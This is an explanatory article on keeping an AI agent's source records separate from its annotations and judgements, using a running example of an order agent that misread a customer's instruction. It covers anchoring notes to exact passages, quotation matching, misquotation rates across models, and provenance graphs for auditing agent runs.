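# Keeping Source Material Intact Beside an AI Agent's Interpretations, So That Its Judgements Can Be Checked

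## What does it mean to keep an agent's sources separate from its interpretations?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read, decide and act over many steps. Much of what it reads comes from outside, such as emails, documents, web pages and database query results. The agent has to interpret this material to act on it, and it often stores the interpretation as a label, a summary or an extracted fact. Keeping sources separate from interpretations means storing the original material unchanged and storing each interpretation as a separate note that refers back to it, so that somebody can check the agent's work afterwards.

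Suppose an agent handles orders for a wholesaler. A customer with several open orders writes, "Ship the Leeds order now. Hold the rest until I confirm." The agent notes "Customer wants all orders held" and holds them all, including the Leeds order. A week later the shop in Leeds has empty shelves, the customer complains, and someone at the wholesaler has to find out what went wrong.

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It assembles the model's input text, runs the tool calls the model makes, and can record both. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex*, a tutorial for developers, uses the word slightly more broadly, for everything around the model, including instructions. The customer's message, stored exactly as it arrived, is a source record. "Customer wants all orders held" is an annotation, a separately stored statement about a source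 record. The decision to hold the Leeds order is a judgement, a conclusion or choice the agent bases on its sources and annotations.

A trace is the ordered record of the whole run: the incoming message, any reasoning the model wrote out, the call to the order system, the system's reply and the final output. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also calls this a transcript or trajectory. Provenance is the recorded history of where an item came from and which steps produced it. For the note, that would be the message it came from, the model that wrote it and the step of the run that produced it. The research survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a trace makes the items of a run open to inspection, and provenance adds the relations among them.

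### Three places to put the note

The agent's note has to go somewhere, and the choice decides what the person investigating the complaint can find out.

| Arrangement | What is in storage afterwards |
|---|---|
| Overwriting | Customer wants all orders held. |
| Inline note | Ship the Leeds order now. Hold the rest until I confirm. Customer wants all orders held. |
| Separate note | Message 1: Ship the Leeds order now. Hold the rest until I confirm. |
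| | Note 1, about message 1: Customer wants all orders held. |

If the agent's note overwrites the customer's message, the reviewer finds a note about a full hold and a Leeds order on hold. The note matches the order's status, so nothing looks wrong. The customer may have asked for a full hold, or the agent may have misread a clear message or filed another customer's message under this account. The harness may also have cut the message short, so that the model saw only "Hold the rest until I confirm." The note is consistent with all four possibilities, which call for different repairs.

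The inline version preserves the customer's words but doesn't mark where they end, so the note in the third sentence reads as hers. She seems to have contradicted herself, and holding everything looks like a cautious response to a muddled message. Any later step that reads the stored message will also treat the note as her words. Brackets or a label around the note would help a good deal, as long as every program that copies the message preserves them and no customer types the same brackets or label.

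When the message and the note are kept separate, the reviewer can see that "the rest" in the message excludes Leeds but the note has "all", so the agent misread the message. If the note had been "Ship Leeds, hold the others" and the agent had held Leeds anyway, the agent would have read the message correctly but failed to follow its own note. She can tell these cases apart because she has the message, the note and the action separately, and the note links to the message, ideally to the exact words it interprets.

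Some systems already keep most of the raw material. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes a hosted service in which the harness runs apart from the environment where code executes. The two are connected by an append-only log, in which new entries can be added but old ones are not changed. The log holds every model call, tool call and result, so a developer can reconstruct a whole run. A log like this would contain the Leeds message if the whole message was sent to the model. Whether it also linked the note to the message would depend on how the system was designed.

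### A summary is a note first and a source afterwards

In a run with several steps, an agent's interpretation at one step can become the source for another. Suppose the agent reads a customer's message and writes the note "Customer wants all orders held." A second step decides each morning which parcels leave the warehouse, and it reads only the notes on each account, never the messages. The note is then a source for the shipping decision, even though it is an interpretation of the customer's message.

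Wang and colleagues note that work on attribution, which links claims to the documents behind them, usually treats each source as given. But an agent may have produced a source itself, through a tool call or by writing it into memory days earlier.

The system therefore has to keep both the message and the note. With only the note, the reviewer can't find the original misreading. If she has only the message, she sees a plain instruction to ship and a shipping step that held the parcel, so she will probably blame the shipping step and spend her time repairing it, even though it did exactly what its input required.

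### What the separation makes possible

The most obvious use of keeping sources separate is finding misreadings, as in the Leeds complaint. To find one, a reviewer has to compare the agent's interpretation with the original words. Even a faithful summary can't replace the original, because the reviewer could only confirm that it is faithful by checking it against the original.

Source material is also useful later, when someone wants to reread it with a different question or a better model. The note on the Leeds order dropped the phrase "until I confirm". If the wholesaler decides in the spring to list every order waiting on a customer's confirmation, it will find this one in the messages but not in the notes. OpenAI's tutorial takes a similar approach. It runs a financial-analyst agent on synthetic company data, captures the traces, adds comments from people and from a model, and turns the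 comments into tests that developers can rerun. A new interpretation should be kept alongside the old one, because anyone who asks why the agent held the Leeds order in the winter needs the note it had then, even if that note was bad.

Stored sources also help settle disputes about what the agent was shown. The customer insists that she told the wholesaler to ship to Leeds, and the stored message confirms this. If she had written only "Hold everything until I confirm", the record would clear the agent. A note in the agent's own words could never do that, because the dispute is about the agent's reading. For this purpose, the source record has to be what the model actually received. A perfect copy from the mail server proves little if the harness passed on only half of the message.

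Keeping sources separate from interpretations does not ensure that the sources are true. The customer may have typed Leeds when she meant Leicester, or an impostor may have written the message, and the archive will preserve the error. Anthropic makes a related point about transcripts, using the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

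Storing a message next to a note also doesn't prove that the agent relied on either. The agent may have held the parcel because the order system returned an error for Leeds, not because of the mistaken note. Wang and colleagues distinguish support, where an item gives good reason for a conclusion, from influence, where it changes what the agent does. For example, a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. The record may also be incomplete. If the customer also phoned and nobody stored the call, the message and note will give a misleading account of the case, even if both are intact. Somebody may also have altered the stored copy.

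### Inscriptions and square brackets

Scholars who publish ancient inscriptions faced this problem long before software existed. Stones break, wear down and get reused as building material, so an editor of a Greek decree often has to supply missing letters. Most readers cannot go and examine the stone. Mahoney, in *Electronic Textual Editing*, explains that photographs cost too much for most of the big printed collections, so it was important for the printed text to show what is physically present and what the editor has added. *Changing the Center of Gravity*, on digital methods in classical studies, argues for recording as much as possible because any stone may disappear or be damaged.

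Each editor used his own signs until a meeting at Leiden in 1931 agreed on a common set, the Leiden Conventions. The University of Waterloo's *Greek Epigraphy* handout lists the main ones. Square brackets enclose letters that the editor believes the mason carved but that are now lost. A dot under a letter means that traces remain but the reading is not absolutely certain.

The dot shows how hard it can be to separate seeing from interpreting. Mahoney describes a worn triangular letter that could be alpha, lambda or delta. If it stands between a nu and a xi, it must be a vowel, so it is alpha. Some editors print the alpha with a dot because the strokes alone don't identify it, while others omit the dot because the context makes the letter certain. Dow (1969), in *Conventions in Editing*, wanted editors to print the dot every time, reporting each letter as it would look in isolation and leaving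 readers to judge how much the context proves.

Dow also describes a case from 1909, when a scholar named Oehler quoted two Athenian inscriptions as calling certain court officials elected, but left out the brackets that mark restored text. An earlier editor had supplied all but the last letter of the word for "elected". Oehler even cited another editor, Dittenberger, in support of the restoration, which Dittenberger had explicitly rejected. Dow thought the officials probably were elected, though no specific evidence shows it. He objected that a guess had passed into the literature as the text of the stone.

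Where the brackets survive, later readers can question what editors restored. In *Alexander and Philippi*, Badian (1993) attacked what he called "history from square brackets". Earlier scholars had filled a gap in the inscription, just before Alexander's name, with words meaning "to the king". Badian's opponent, N. G. L. Hammond, accepted this restoration and called it almost certain. The restoration supported the theory that official texts before about 331 BC normally gave the ruler of Macedon the title of king. Without claiming that the theory was false, Badian objected that the only evidence for it was text that modern editors had supplied, and he offered other words for the gap. He could make that argument because the brackets showed which letters were on the stone and which came from editors.

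The Leiden system is a careful form of the inline arrangement for storing notes, and it has the same weaknesses. Readers need a key to understand the marks, and the key can change. Dow points out that for most of the century before 1932, angle brackets in Greek editions meant that the letters should be deleted, while afterwards they usually meant that the editor had added them. Mahoney regrets that the system has no sign for how confident the editor is, and that editors disagree about which corrections are too obvious to mark. Digital editions reduce some of these problems. The coding behind Inscriptions of Israel/Palestine's *Conventional Transcription Symbols* stores the uncorrected letters and the editor's correction as a pair, and the reader can hover over the correction to see the original.

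### Notes that stand outside the text

People who worked with large bodies of language data developed a way to move the notes out of the text altogether. Markup is coding that labels parts of a text as a word, a sentence or a name, and it normally sits in the text itself. *Hyperlink semantics for standoff markup of read-only documents* (Thompson and McKelvie, 1997) described standoff annotation, which is stored outside the source and points into it. Thompson and McKelvie wanted it for texts that are read-only or too large to copy, and for texts whose owners restrict distribution when the annotators want to give their work away. They also wanted to allow annotations that overlap in ways a single nested structure cannot hold, as when a sentence in a poem starts in the middle of one line and ends in the middle of the next.

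One scheme gives every word and punctuation mark in the base text an identifier. A separate file marks a sentence by pointing to its first and last items, such as word 12 and punctuation mark 4, and software presents the two files as one text with the sentences marked. A separate file can also correct a read-only text. If word 15 is "tiem", the file can supply "time" for that word and take everything else from the original.

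The TEI wiki's *Stand-off markup*, maintained by the community behind a widely used text-encoding standard, describes this arrangement as the natural one for images and sound. A file in XML, a common markup format, cannot hold the raw data of a photograph or recording as its text, so the annotation has to point to an area of the image or a stretch of time. *Extending standoff annotation* (Stührenberg, 2014) presents a format that covers text, audio, and still and moving images. An agent's sources are about as varied when it reads screenshots and scanned invoices along with email.

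Thompson and McKelvie's correction method, which they called "invisible mending", leaves the original intact on disk, but a program that reads the combined text receives only the corrected word, "time". If an agent reads the corrected text, a reviewer who opens the original sees something the agent never saw. The harness therefore has to record which version went into the model.

### Where data came from, and why it is there

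Database researchers added the history of each item, or its provenance. *Data Provenance* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) describes as a problem that this history typically disappears as people copy, transcribe and transform databases. A companion paper, *Why and Where* (Buneman and Tan, 2001), distinguishes where-provenance, the place in the source from which a value was extracted, from why-provenance, the source data that had some influence on the value being there.

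*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) uses the example of a small travel website with one table of agencies and another of tours. A query asks for the name and phone number of every agency that offers a boat trip, and one row of the answer is HarborCruz, 831-3000. The phone number comes from the agencies table, which is its where-provenance. The why-provenance of the answer row also includes the row that lists HarborCruz's boat trip to Monterey. The trip's destination and price don't appear in the answer, but HarborCruz would not be there without the trip. Another agency, BayTours, has two boat trips, and either is enough to include it, so deleting one would not change the answer.

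The same distinction applies to the Leeds note. With only the note and the customer's message, a reviewer can trace "held" to "Hold" and see that "all" has no source in the message. It is much harder to find out why the agent wrote "all". A database can compute why-provenance because the query is an explicit formula that anyone can inspect and run again. A language model writes its note without such a formula. The harness can log that the message was in the model's input, but finding out which words in that input led to the mistake requires experiment or inference.

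## How is an annotation tied to the exact passage it interprets?

A reviewer can match "held" in the agent's note to "Hold" in the customer's message by eye, because the message is only two sentences long. If the customer had sent a sixty-page contract, the reviewer would need a pointer to the right clause. An annotation's pointer to the passage it interprets is called an anchor.

A precise anchor makes a claim faster to check. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, had three graduate students judge whether claims in news summaries followed from the cited material. The median judgement took 27 seconds when a conventional system cited a whole passage, and 8 seconds when Guan's system cited the exact words.

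### Character offsets and what protects them

The simplest anchor is a pair of character offsets, which are positions counted from the start of the text. The customer's message reads:

> Ship the Leeds order now. Hold the rest until I confirm.

Character positions start at 0, and spaces and full stops count as characters. The S of "Ship" is character 0, the H of "Hold" is character 26 and the last full stop is character 55. By convention, a range includes its start position and excludes its end position, so the second sentence is [26,56). Its length is 56 − 26 = 30 characters.

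Offsets are compact, but they break easily. If someone inserts "Hi, " at the front of the message, every later character moves four places, and [26,56) selects "ow. Hold the rest until I conf". A reader can't detect the error from the two numbers alone. After a longer insertion, the same offsets might select a different sentence, which would look like a valid anchor.

A source record shouldn't change once it is in storage, but one email usually exists in several versions, and offsets counted in one version are wrong in another. The mail server holds a formatted copy with a signature. The harness extracts plain text from that copy and may add the sender's name at the top before the model reads it.

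Storing the quoted text with the offsets fixes most of this. Software compares "Hold the rest until I confirm." with the text now at [26,56). The two differ, so it searches for the quotation and finds it at [30,60).

Storing a little of the text before and after the quotation helps when the same sentence occurs twice. It also helps detect changes outside the quotation that affect its meaning. Suppose one version of the message says "Derby" where the original says "Leeds". The names are the same length, so the offsets still select the right sentence and the quotation still matches. But "the rest" now includes the Leeds order. The change can be detected because the stored text before the quotation, "Ship the Leeds order now. ", no longer matches.

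Finally, the anchor can include a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from the whole source. Changing even one character anywhere in the source changes the hash, so a mismatch shows that this isn't the version the annotator used. The hash can't show where the change is or repair the anchor. *ContextNest* (2026), a specification for managing the documents that agents read, similarly requires the audit trace to record both the document's version and the section the agent read.

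### The Leeds note in a standard format

The W3C, which sets standards for the web, adopted the Web Annotation Data Model in 2017. An annotation in this model has a body, which is the comment, and a target, which is the thing the comment is about. Inside the target, a selector picks out the passage and a state identifies the version of the source. Here is the agent's note, without the opening line that names the standard:

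```json
{
  "id": "note-1",
  "type": "Annotation",
  "body": {
    "type": "TextualBody",
    "value": "Customer wants all orders held."
  },
  "target": {
    "source": "message-1",
    "state": {
      "type": "TimeState",
      "sourceDate": "2026-01-12T09:30:00Z",
      "cached": "copies/HASH-OF-MESSAGE-1"
    },
    "selector": [
      {
        "type": "TextPositionSelector",
        "start": 26,
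        "end": 56
      },
      {
        "type": "TextQuoteSelector",
        "exact": "Hold the rest until I confirm.",
        "prefix": "Ship the Leeds order now. ",
        "suffix": ""
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

The text position selector holds the offsets. The text quote selector holds the quotation and the text around it, with an empty suffix because the message ends with the quotation. The state gives a date and the location of a saved copy. Software has to process the state first so that it applies the selectors to the right version. W3C calls position selectors "very brittle", so it recommends adding a state to them. W3C's states have no field for a hash, so the example uses the hash as the saved copy's name.

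W3C also published the selectors and states separately for developers whose software doesn't involve annotation, so a harness can use them without adopting the whole model.

### Why the model should quote and leave the counting to code

When the agent's model writes a note, it often can't give accurate character offsets for the passage the note interprets. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) explains why. A model reads text as tokens, which are chunks that often contain several characters, and it learns only indirectly how many characters each token has, so its offsets are informed guesses.

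In one of the experiments, models marked the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The score, out of 100, combines how much of the marked text was correct with how much of the correct text the model marked. Llama-3.3-70B scored 27.7 when it gave the names' positions as character offsets, and 81.7 when it copied out the names and ordinary code located them. Printing position numbers before each word of the input raised the offset score to 70.0.

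Llama-3.3-70B is an old model, and Semin and colleagues ran their main tests without extended reasoning. They found that reasoning can help, for instance when the model numbers the characters one by one, but it uses many more tokens. Some researchers still ask models for offsets. *CANS* (2026), a paper on steering language models, asks GPT-5.6 Sol to return offsets and to check that they recover the exact text. This may well work with a strong model, but one line of ordinary code can do the check without miscounting, and code can also find the offsets once the model has supplied the words.

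Another way to get an anchor is to have the model return the whole text with tags around the relevant passage, and have code work out the offsets from the tags. *SiniticMTError* (2025) does this for translation errors in Chinese languages. Semin and colleagues found tagging the most consistent method across their tasks, but the model has to reproduce the entire source, which takes many output tokens for a long contract. They also built LogitMatch, which allows the model to produce only tokens that continue some passage of the source while it is writing a quotation. This prevents the model from inventing a passage, though it may still pick the wrong one. LogitMatch needs control over how the model selects each token, so it suits models that an organisation runs itself.

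### How code finds the quotation

Models tend to tidy text as they copy it. They correct spelling, change capitals and adjust spacing. In one of Semin and colleagues' examples, Llama turned "Saint - Gaudens" into "Saint-Gaudens", and the quotation no longer matched its source. The matching code has to tolerate this kind of change without letting invented quotations through. A typical procedure has four steps:

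1. **Exact match.** Search the source for the quotation, character for character. "Hold the rest until I confirm." is at [26,56).
2. **Normalised match.** If that fails, put both texts into a plainer form, for example lower case with single spaces and no punctuation, and search again. "hold the rest, until I confirm" now matches. The code then converts the position back into offsets in the original.
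3. **Fuzzy match.** If that fails too, find the most similar stretch of the source and accept it if the similarity reaches a set threshold.
4. **Rejection.** Otherwise, discard the quotation or send it back to the model.

Guan combines the normalised and fuzzy steps and sets the similarity threshold at 0.85. Similarity is 1 minus the ratio of characters inserted or deleted to the combined length of the two texts. *Interaction-finder* (Chapman and Lassmann, 2026), a tool that searches biology papers for links between genes, cells and diseases, accepts quotations that score at least 0.8. It sends those that score between 0.75 and 0.8 back to the model with a suggested correction.

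Rejecting a quotation can also lead to withdrawing the judgement that depended on it. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that checks whether a research paper's claims are new, automatically withdraws a finding that earlier work refutes a claim if it can't verify a quotation supporting that finding.

Fuzzy matching can let through a serious error. Suppose the model returns "Don't hold the rest until I confirm." In plain form that is 34 characters against the original's 29, with five characters inserted, so the similarity is 1 − 5/63, or 0.92. The quotation passes even though it reverses the instruction. The anchor should therefore store the source's words, not the model's version. Keeping the model's version too is useful, because an added "don't" may be where the agent's misreading began.

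Normalisation can also remove too much. *Application of large language models to the annotation of cell lines* compares a strict check with one that removes everything except letters and digits. The gap between the two results shows how many failures come only from differences in dashes, full stops and similar characters. This measurement is useful, but the looser check would be dangerous for an order desk because it would treat "1.5 tonnes" and "15 tonnes" as the same text.

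### How often models misquote

*VetScore* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to answer veterinary questions from research articles and to support each claim with an excerpt and its line numbers. The table gives the percentage of excerpts that passed as the check became more lenient.

| Model | Exact, on the cited lines | Exact, anywhere in the source | Allowing ellipses and formatting changes | Also allowing faithful paraphrase |
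|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3 | 94.1 | 98.3 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 96.6 | 99.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 84.4 | 87.3 | 93.8 | 98.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 80.7 | 96.5 | 99.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4 | 77.0 | 91.0 | 98.1 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5 | 49.7 | 62.1 | 85.5 |

Most of the failed excerpts alter the source text rather than invent it. Mistral Small 4 is the exception, with more than 14% of its excerpts at least partly fabricated. The first two columns differ because some genuine quotations have the wrong line numbers, which is another reason to use code to locate passages. A model sorted the mismatches for the last two columns, and its labels matched the researchers' in 89% of a sample of 100.

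Other studies also find that small models misquote more. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on questions about clinical guidelines. Allowing for formatting and ellipses, the share of quotations that were verbatim ranged from 66.2% to 100% across the models, and eleven reached at least 94.5%. Chapman and Lassmann's tool located 98% of about 200,000 quotations. When they ran one topic with three sizes of GPT-5, the failure rate was 13% for the smallest, 2% for the middle one and 1% for the largest.

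A quotation can also fail to match because of an error in the check itself. The pipeline in *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026), which collects facts about plants and animals, verified 90.12% of 5.4 million quotations. Some of the others failed because the database stored a backslash before each quotation mark, so no quotation containing a quotation mark could match. Others failed because the pipeline had never saved their source text in the column it searched. The true rate of faithful quotation was therefore higher, but the paper's figures don't show by how much.

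### What a match proves

A successful match proves only that the quoted words are in the source. In the Leeds case, the customer did write "Hold the rest until I confirm," so the quotation matches even though the note wrongly interprets it as a request to hold all orders.

Zhang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. In one answer, the model recommended low-dose aspirin in pregnancy "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The quotation covered the aspirin and the dose, but not when to start. A model judged whether the quotations supported the claims, and it agreed closely with two of the researchers on a sample of 70.

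When Zhang and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, it usually found the missing evidence there, and the share of supported claims rose to 85.1%. Most of the shortfall came from quoting too little, and a prompt that required a quotation for every point of a claim helped most models somewhat. Chapman and Lassmann checked one extracted link by hand for each of their 60 topics, and the passage supported the link in 54. Even when a passage fully supports a note, the agent may not have relied on it, and showing that it did takes different evidence.

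An accurate quotation can also leave out something important. "Hold the rest" matches the source exactly but drops the condition "until I confirm". Quotations that join separate fragments are riskier still. *GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions and answers on Canadian law, found that its model often joined the opening of a legal provision to the one subparagraph that applied, skipping the text between. Lawyers quote this way too, so GRACE accepts a quotation if every fragment occurs verbatim in the act. Applied to the Leeds message, that rule would accept "Hold … the Leeds order". Requiring the fragments to appear in their original order would rule out that quotation but still allow "Ship … the rest". It is safer to give each fragment its own anchor and show the reviewer the text between them.

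### Repeated passages, awkward characters and overlapping notes

Email threads repeat a lot of text because each reply tends to include the earlier messages. If the customer wrote "Hold the rest until I confirm." on Monday about one set of orders and again on Thursday about another, the quotation alone matches both. Under W3C's rule, the quotation selects every match. The CANS instructions are to use the first match, which in a thread may be in the wrong message. Guan lists matching the wrong occurrence among the errors his method can still make.

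When a quoted phrase appears more than once in the source, the model can add an occurrence number, such as 2 for the second "Hold the rest". In Semin and colleagues' tests, this raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 48.5 to 86.5 on an artificial task with many repeated phrases, but the model again has to do some counting. For an agent's notes, a simpler rule is to reject any quotation that matches more than one passage and ask the model for a longer one.

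Two programs can also count the same text differently. If the customer's message starts with a thumbs-up emoji and a space, "Hold" begins at position 28 in Python, which counts the emoji as one character, but at 29 in JavaScript, which counts it as two units. An accented letter such as é can also change the count, since a computer can store it as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent. The geoextent software, which finds places and dates in text, converts accented letters to the single-character form before counting, according to its documentation, *Highlighting matches from the text/NER source*. It returns the offsets with the converted text, the unit of counting and the name of the conversion, and guarantees that the offsets select exactly the words it reports. An agent's harness could do the same, provided it also keeps the message as it arrived.

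Separate notes can overlap in storage without interfering with each other. One note might cover "Hold the rest" at [26,39) and another "the rest until I confirm" at [31,55). Displaying overlapping notes is harder. Where two highlights overlap, geoextent's display keeps the longer and drops the shorter. Under that rule, a note on the whole message, such as "customer email", would hide every other note on it, so a reviewer's screen needs some way to show that hidden notes exist.

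### Sources that are not plain text

W3C's model allows one selector to refine another, so an annotation on a PDF can name page 10 and then quote a phrase on that page. The quotation has to match the text that software extracted from the PDF. For a scanned invoice, that text is itself an interpretation of an image. If the character recognition read £1,500 as £7,500, the quotation will match the wrong figure, so the anchor also needs to point to the region of the page.

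For images, W3C's model can describe the region as a polygon, relative to the picture's dimensions. A harness that shrinks a screenshot before the AI sees it creates the same problem as the inserted "Hi, ", because coordinates from the smaller version point to the wrong place on the original. The anchor therefore has to include which version it refers to. A transcript makes a recorded phone call searchable, but a reviewer who doubts the transcript needs the start and end times to find the passage in the recording. For files with no readable text, such as a disk image, W3C's model identifies the passage by its byte positions.

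An anchor to a database value should name a row and column in the stored result, not in the live database, because live rows often change. The order system might show the Leeds order as "open" when the agent looks and "held" a minute later.

Web pages change too, and *Fuzzy Anchoring* (csillag, 2013) explains how the commenting tool Hypothesis reattaches comments when they do. Hypothesis stores the passage's place in the page's structure, its offsets, and the quotation with 32 characters on either side. It tries the structure first and then the offsets, checking each result against the quotation. If both fail, it looks for the surrounding text, allowing small differences, and compares what lies between with the quotation. If that fails too, it searches for text similar to the quotation alone. If the passage has gone, the comment becomes an "orphan" (Hypothesis, *Showing Orphaned Annotations*).

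A tolerant search, which accepts near matches, works well for readers who want to see old comments on the current page, but it can mislead someone checking an agent. If a supplier's page said "delivery in 3 days" when the agent read it and now says "delivery in 8 days", the search will attach the agent's note to the new sentence, and the agent will appear to have misread it. The note should stay attached to a saved copy of the page as the agent received it. W3C's model provides for such a copy. It can also record the details of the request, which matter because the same address may return a web page to one program and a PDF to another.

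### Attaching the author's intent

Human authors can also annotate their own text for an agent. *Steer AI Writing With Footnotes for Agents* (Husain, 2026) describes Subtext, a format by Bryan Bischof and Adam Conway of the investment firm Theory Ventures. The firm's investors write long memos that contain important decisions, and an agent that rewrites the prose can lose those decisions. Subtext leaves each sentence unchanged and attaches the author's clarifications and open questions to it as metadata, so that the agent has them when it rewrites.

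Suppose a manager at the wholesaler drafts the line "We will hold your orders until you confirm them." An agent told to make it friendlier might produce "We'll keep your orders safe for you." If the manager attaches a note to her sentence, such as "The customer's confirmation is what releases the order, so keep it", the agent has a reason to preserve the condition, and a reviewer can see that it mattered. Because she wrote the sentence, her note is first-hand evidence of what she meant.

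Anchoring is harder here because the agent is supposed to change the text. A quotation or a hash stops matching as soon as the agent rewrites the sentence, so the note has to follow the sentence another way, for instance through an identifier. If the agent merges two sentences, the new one needs both notes. Husain describes a demonstration but gives no figures on how often agents keep the author's intent with or without the notes.

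## What must the record contain besides the source and the note?

The customer's message, the agent's note and the anchor between them are enough to show that the agent misread the Leeds instruction. The reviewer at the wholesaler will soon also want to know which other orders the agent handled on the basis of that note, which version of the model wrote it, on which other accounts that version wrote notes, and whether anybody has corrected the note since. To find out, she needs the steps of the run, the links between the items in it, and a few details about each note.

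### Entities, activities and agents

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) is a standard vocabulary for recording where almost anything came from. It describes a thing's history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as the customer's message or the agent's note. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities, as when the model reads the message and writes the note. PROV uses "agent" for anything that bears some responsibility for what happened, including people and organisations as well as software, so a record can state that the software acted on the wholesaler's behalf.

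Three relations do most of the work: an activity used an entity, an activity generated an entity, and one entity derives from another. In PROV's notation, the history of the Leeds note looks like this:

```
entity(message1)
entity(note1)
activity(reading1, 2026-01-12T09:30:05, 2026-01-12T09:30:09)

used(reading1, message1, 2026-01-12T09:30:05)
wasGeneratedBy(note1, reading1, 2026-01-12T09:30:09)
wasDerivedFrom(note1, message1)

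agent(orderAgent)
agent(wholesaler)
wasAssociatedWith(reading1, orderAgent)
actedOnBehalfOf(orderAgent, wholesaler)
```

The times are optional but useful. PROV defines usage as the moment when an activity begins to use an entity, and the entity can't have affected the activity before then. If the customer sent a second message at 09:31, the reviewer can rule it out as a cause of the note.

Derivation is a stronger claim than use and generation combined. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The artist used the paint and produced a picture, but the picture doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, an AI agent's input contains a lot of material that doesn't contribute to its output. If the harness gave the model the customer's message along with forty pages of delivery terms, the reading step used both, but the note may not derive from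 the delivery terms. Under PROV, whoever writes the record decides whether a derivation holds.

### Nine relations, with the Leeds order as the example

PROV cannot record whether the message supports the note, because it does not compare the content of two items. Wang and colleagues extend PROV for AI agents by adding relations for support and contradiction. They keep PROV's relations for use, generation and derivation, and give four others a stricter meaning.

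They also sort everything in a run into two groups. Evidence units, such as messages, notes and tool results, have content that can be compared with other content. Execution units, such as tool calls, are events with an actor and a time interval. An ordinary log often stores a call and its reply as one entry, which has to be split to make the graph. The reviewer can then check separately whether the reply was true and whether the agent should have made the call.

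Here is the Leeds case, with the execution units in round brackets. The "Leeds step" is the call that sets the Leeds order's status to "ship" or "hold".

```
message 1 --> (reading step) --> note 1 --> (Leeds step) --> reply: "Leeds order held"
```

These arrows show only which step received or produced which item. The full graph can hold nine kinds of link, in four families.

| Family | Relation | When it holds | In the Leeds case |
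|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support | Support | An item, taken as true, gives good enough reason for a claim or a step | Note 1 supports holding the Leeds order |
| | Contradict | Two items can't both be true of the same time | Message 1 and note 1 |
| | Invalidate | A later item, at least as authoritative, makes a claim or step unusable | The customer's complaint invalidates note 1 |
| Content derivation | Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | Note 1 derives from message 1 |
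| Causal dependence | Trigger | A step would not have happened at all without the item | The arrival of message 1 starts the reading step |
| | Depend-on | A step would have gone differently if the item had been missing or different | The Leeds step depends on note 1 |
| Procedural dependence | Use | The harness supplied the item to the step | The Leeds step used note 1 |
| | Generate | The step produced the item | The reading step generated note 1 |
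| | Update | A new version takes the place of an old one in the same location | The order's status changes from "open" to "held" |

Each family needs a different kind of check. Someone can establish support by reading the two items side by side, but establishing causal dependence usually requires removing an item and running the step again. The log records use and generation directly.

Note 1 supports the hold even though it is false, because support is judged as if the item's content were true. If the customer had wanted everything held, holding Leeds would have been right. Annotators have to decide in advance how much reason is "good enough", since two reviewers with different thresholds will draw different graphs.

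A source can invalidate a note only if it is newer than the note. The complaint that came a week later can therefore invalidate note 1, but the original message can't, even though it contradicts the note, because it is older.

### Influence without support, and support without influence

The customer's message influenced the hold on Leeds, because without it there would have been no note, so the agent would have shipped the order as usual. But the message doesn't support the hold, since the customer asked for Leeds to go out immediately. The graph therefore has a Depend-on link between the Leeds step and message 1, but no Support link.

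A reviewer who checks only the last link in the chain would miss this fault, because the note does support the hold. The fault is one link earlier, where the note is derived from the message but not supported by it. Wang and colleagues call this combination an attributable hallucination.

A source can also support a judgement without having influenced it. Suppose the accounts department had listed the Leeds order as unpaid, with an instruction not to ship before payment, in a file the agent never opened. The file gives good reason to hold the order, but it can't have affected the agent's decision. If the reviewer asks only whether the hold was justified, she will approve it, and the agent will make the same misreading on another order where no unpaid invoice justifies a hold.

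If the harness had included that file in the model's input, the log would contain a Use link, but only a test of reliance could show whether the file made any difference.

### The evidence view

The full graph of a long run is large, and someone who only wants to check whether a claim is justified doesn't need most of it. Wang and colleagues define a smaller graph, the evidence view, which keeps the links for support, contradiction, invalidation and derivation and drops the causal and procedural ones.

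It also adds a new kind of link, the support candidate, which marks an item and a claim that a reviewer may want to compare. Software adds one when content could have travelled from the item to the claim through at least one logged step, and nobody has yet recorded a support or invalidation judgement about the pair. In the survey's worked example, a graph of 20 links keeps 7, drops 13 and gains 4. One of the 4 indicates that a memory item contradicted by later evidence may have reached the final answer.

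The evidence view doesn't show which sources the agent used. For the unpaid invoice, it lists both the note and the accounts file as support for the hold, even though the agent acted on the note and never saw the file. Two runs that worked quite differently can have the same evidence view, so nobody can rebuild the full graph from it. A system that stores only the evidence view can help people check claims, but they can't use it to tell whether text from an outside email changed a tool call.

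### Where each link comes from

Some links are facts from a log and others are somebody's opinion. Wang and colleagues therefore label each link with its origin.

The harness records an instrumented link as it runs. Use and Generate links are always instrumented, and Trigger links sometimes are, as when the harness starts the reading step because a message has arrived. A person or a model adds an inferred link afterwards. Depend-on links are always inferred, because a log can't show what would have happened otherwise. A declared link is the agent's own assertion, for example "Held at the customer's request, see message 1." Wang and colleagues treat declared links as the weakest. They also count links taken from the model's written reasoning as declared, since the model produced that text and it may not match how the model reached its decision. The fourth origin, derived, is only for links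 that software computes from the rest of the graph, such as support candidates.

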